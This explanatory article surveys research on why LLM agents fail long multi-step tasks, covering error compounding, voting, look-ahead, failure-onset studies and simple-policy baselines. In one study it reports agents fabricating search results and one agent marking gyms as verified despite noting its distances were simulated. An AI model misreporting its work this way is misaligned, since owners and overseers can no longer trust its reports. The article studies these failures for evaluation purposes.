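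The error rate per move also stayed steady as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, but the moves seem to get harder when models write the whole solution in one answer. A model whose first mistake typically comes at move 40 would solve the five-disk puzzle about 58% of the time if its error rate were constant, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. Although the comparison involves different models, it suggests that the difficulty came from producing one long answer rather than from the larger stack of disks.

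Meyerson and colleagues chose the rule and the division into steps themselves, and they describe their result as a test of execution, not insight. The million moves show that a long task made of simple steps mainly tests reliability, which a designer can increase by adding more votes. They are therefore not evidence that the model can plan a long task.

### A few hard steps

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time, voting until one move leads by three votes selects the right move only 23% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead lowers that to 2%.

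Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in Checker Jumping. They also supplied the solution method and asked for one move per call. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. On larger Checker Jumping puzzles, the model made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. A Checker Jumping puzzle with 15 pieces a side takes 255 moves, the same as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so the number of moves can't account for the difference.

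Their remedy was to have the model look ahead when its votes disagreed. It predicted the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before, and voted on the current move as it appeared in those longer predictions. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, had these success rates over 50 runs per size:

| Pieces per side | Moves needed | Voting on single moves | With look-ahead |
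|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

A benchmark that included only 14 and 15 pieces would show a total collapse at 15, while one that included only 14 and 16 would show almost no decline. Two levels are therefore too few to establish even that an agent passes low levels and fails high ones. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which moves are hard.

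### Reading a cause from the shape of a curve

Some researchers try to infer the cause of failure from how suddenly scores fall. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold that varied with the puzzle. They hypothesized that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse.

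But a model with a constant error rate also collapses on the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. At 99% accuracy per move, success falls from 73% with five disks to 53% with six, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Utsho and colleagues give the same compounding formula in their description of the puzzle.

DeepSeek-R1's results in the Apple study fit this pattern. It solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. Squaring 18.2% gives an expected success rate of about 3% with nine disks, and at that rate a model would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. The drop could therefore occur without any change in how the model reasons.

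### Where failures start

To find out whether an agent failed because it planned badly, researchers can trace failed runs back to their first error. Wang and colleagues did this in November 2026 for 95 failed runs, and the median error occurred 18% of the way through. About a quarter of the errors occurred while an agent was deliberating or dividing up the task, and just over a third while it was carrying out an action. By type, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 11% came from misreading or dropping an observation. Another 26% were fabrications, such as made-up search results, which are serious errors but would not normally be called planning failures.

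In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to check some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and later repeated the mistake in another form.

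These findings also give the strongest reason to blame planning. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so going back to an earlier point would have repeated it. Sticking to a plan despite evidence against it is also a failure of strategic coherence, even if the agent's original mistake was misreading a web page.

The early onset is less striking than it sounds. In 59 of the runs, the agents belonged to a system whose runs last about nine steps, so 18% of the way through is the second step. Recording the first fault that mattered also makes an early onset more likely. If three such faults fall at random points in a run, the earliest is in the first 21% half the time. But the study found a second independent fault in only about a third of the runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Wang and colleagues also cite a study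 of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

All the runs come from older systems. Claude annotated them, and Wang and colleagues have not yet checked its judgements against those of human annotators reading the same runs. They did compare 88 of Claude's judgements with existing human labels, which answer a slightly different question by identifying the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. There is also no matching sample of successful runs, so it is unclear whether ignoring evidence is more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

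A text search, which didn't depend on the annotator, showed that 26 of 58 runs in one part of the source data ended when a content filter blocked the coordinating model. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those 25 failures. Anyone who used these runs to study planning would have counted harness crashes as agents' mistakes.

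### Perfect help with one skill

Researchers can test causes more directly by supplying a missing skill and checking whether the score rises. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) did this in three simple games with a helper that was never wrong. The helper could suggest the next subtask on a best route, describe the current state, or replace the history with a short summary of that state.

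| Game | What the agent does | Most useful help |
|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | Deletes items from a list, left to right, until it matches a target | Clearing the history |
| TreeWorld | Searches a branching structure for a particular value | Describing the state |
| GridWorld | Walks to a goal while avoiding holes | Suggesting the next subtask |

Rakhsha and colleagues report that help with planning consistently improved performance, while the value of other kinds of help depended on the game and the model. In ListWorld, however, planning help made little difference to the Gemma 3 models. Comparing the two lists shows which items to delete, and the hard part is tracking positions, which shift after every deletion. Clearing the history helped the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but harmed those with 14 and 32 billion, which gained more from a description of the state.

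Carrying out the subtask suggested by the planning help is always one of the best available actions, so the help would benefit an agent that had misread the map or lost its place as well as one that struggles to look ahead. A higher score with this help is therefore consistent with weak planning but doesn't prove it.

In some long games, the agents took a best action more than 60% of the time but almost never succeeded, as the compounding formula predicts. In ListWorld, one wrong deletion makes the target unreachable.

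The models were small or old and ran without their reasoning mode, so the ranking of skills may not hold for current models. The method would still work. If an agent has a positive horizon residual on a task, perfect help could show which skill is responsible.

### From one puzzle to other tasks

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few solutions to larger crossings because the web has few examples. They warn against comparing difficulty between puzzles, and use size only to track a model's performance within one puzzle. Utsho and colleagues likewise found that improvements on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. HORIZON also found different breaking points for web, robot and operating-system tasks, which is reason for the same caution.

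Agents perform worse on longer tasks in almost every setting researchers have examined. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) covers 13 categories of long command-line work, and frontier models still struggle with it even though the scoring gives partial credit. The broad claim that agents finish long tasks less reliably than short ones therefore generalises well, but a particular breaking point, such as eight disks, does not.

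The benchmark paper also suggests that long-horizon execution is more than a problem of local reasoning, because several mid-range models make substantial progress on tasks they don't finish. But errors compounding across steps can alone produce this gap between progress and completion, as they could in DeepPlanning.

### What a passed level shows

Success at a high level can mislead as much as failure. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues restricted River Crossing to solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes about 200 trips. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three.

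With a boat that holds four people, the puzzle needs no planning. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back and collects the next pair, until everyone is across. Every actor always has their own manager present, so no trip can break the rule. The first trip takes two pairs across and each of the other 98 pairs needs two more trips, for a total of 197. A boat that holds three can't carry two pairs, so some actors and managers have to separate, and the player has to work out who can safely wait with whom. A designer who graded these puzzles by number of trips would rank the easy one as the hardest.

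A model may also pass because it remembers the answer. Many textbooks include the program for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that writes it correctly for 15 disks may only be recalling it. A memorised list of moves would fail from an unusual but legal starting arrangement, though a model might still know a more general program.

To interpret a score, readers need to know what a simple policy would get on the same task. A simple policy is a fixed rule that doesn't look ahead, such as restocking whatever sold yesterday. Suppose an agent earns 88% of the best possible profit in the shop. That sounds like good planning, but if the restocking rule earns 85%, the agent has gained only 3 of the 15 points that better planning could add. The comparison can be written as:

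Share of the gap closed = (agent − simple policy) / (solver − simple policy)

Here it is 20%. The solver gives the best possible score and proves that the task has a solution. It should work with the same information as the agent, or the gap will include the value of knowing facts hidden from the agent. RetailBench's hand-written policy and CEO-Bench's rule-based program both had advantages that the agents lacked, so neither gives an entirely fair measure of the agents' planning.

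A designer can also use a simple policy to test whether a higher level requires more planning. On the Tower of Hanoi, the fixed rule scores 100% with any number of disks, so adding disks doesn't increase the need for planning. In River Crossing, always keeping pairs together works with a boat for four but fails with a boat for three, even though the puzzles solvable with the smaller boat have much shorter solutions. If the simple policy falls further behind the solver as the level rises, the designer has better grounds to say the axis measures planning. The policy can also fall behind because the task needs more arithmetic or memory, so the designer still has to hold those requirements fixed.

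### Leaving an agent unsupervised

An owner deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised doesn't need to know whether its failures come from planning. An agent that goes bankrupt in the fifty-day shop because the harness lost its notes has still lost the money. A failed level is therefore a good reason to supervise that agent in that harness on similar work, but a weaker reason to distrust the same model in a different harness.

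Passing a level supports a claim only about similar tasks. Even for those tasks, an agent that completes 50 representative runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. That would mean about three failures in the next 50 jobs. Repeating one job under the same conditions gives even less assurance, because the same hard step may be absent from every run.

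Task completion is also an incomplete measure. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task from completing it without breaking any rules, and from stopping safely when the agent can't continue. If a benchmark scored only completion, an agent that completed the task but cheated its suppliers would get full marks, and one that stopped and asked for help would get none. The study's 95 runs can't be used to estimate how much damage agents do, because they all took place in sandboxes and no agent harmed an outside system.

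The study's annotator judged that an independent checker that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the problem in 74% of the failed runs. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95. These figures are estimates, because nobody has rerun the tasks with these safeguards in place. They suggest that an owner should have a person or another system check the plan and its supporting facts early in a run, rather than rely on undoing the agent's work afterwards.
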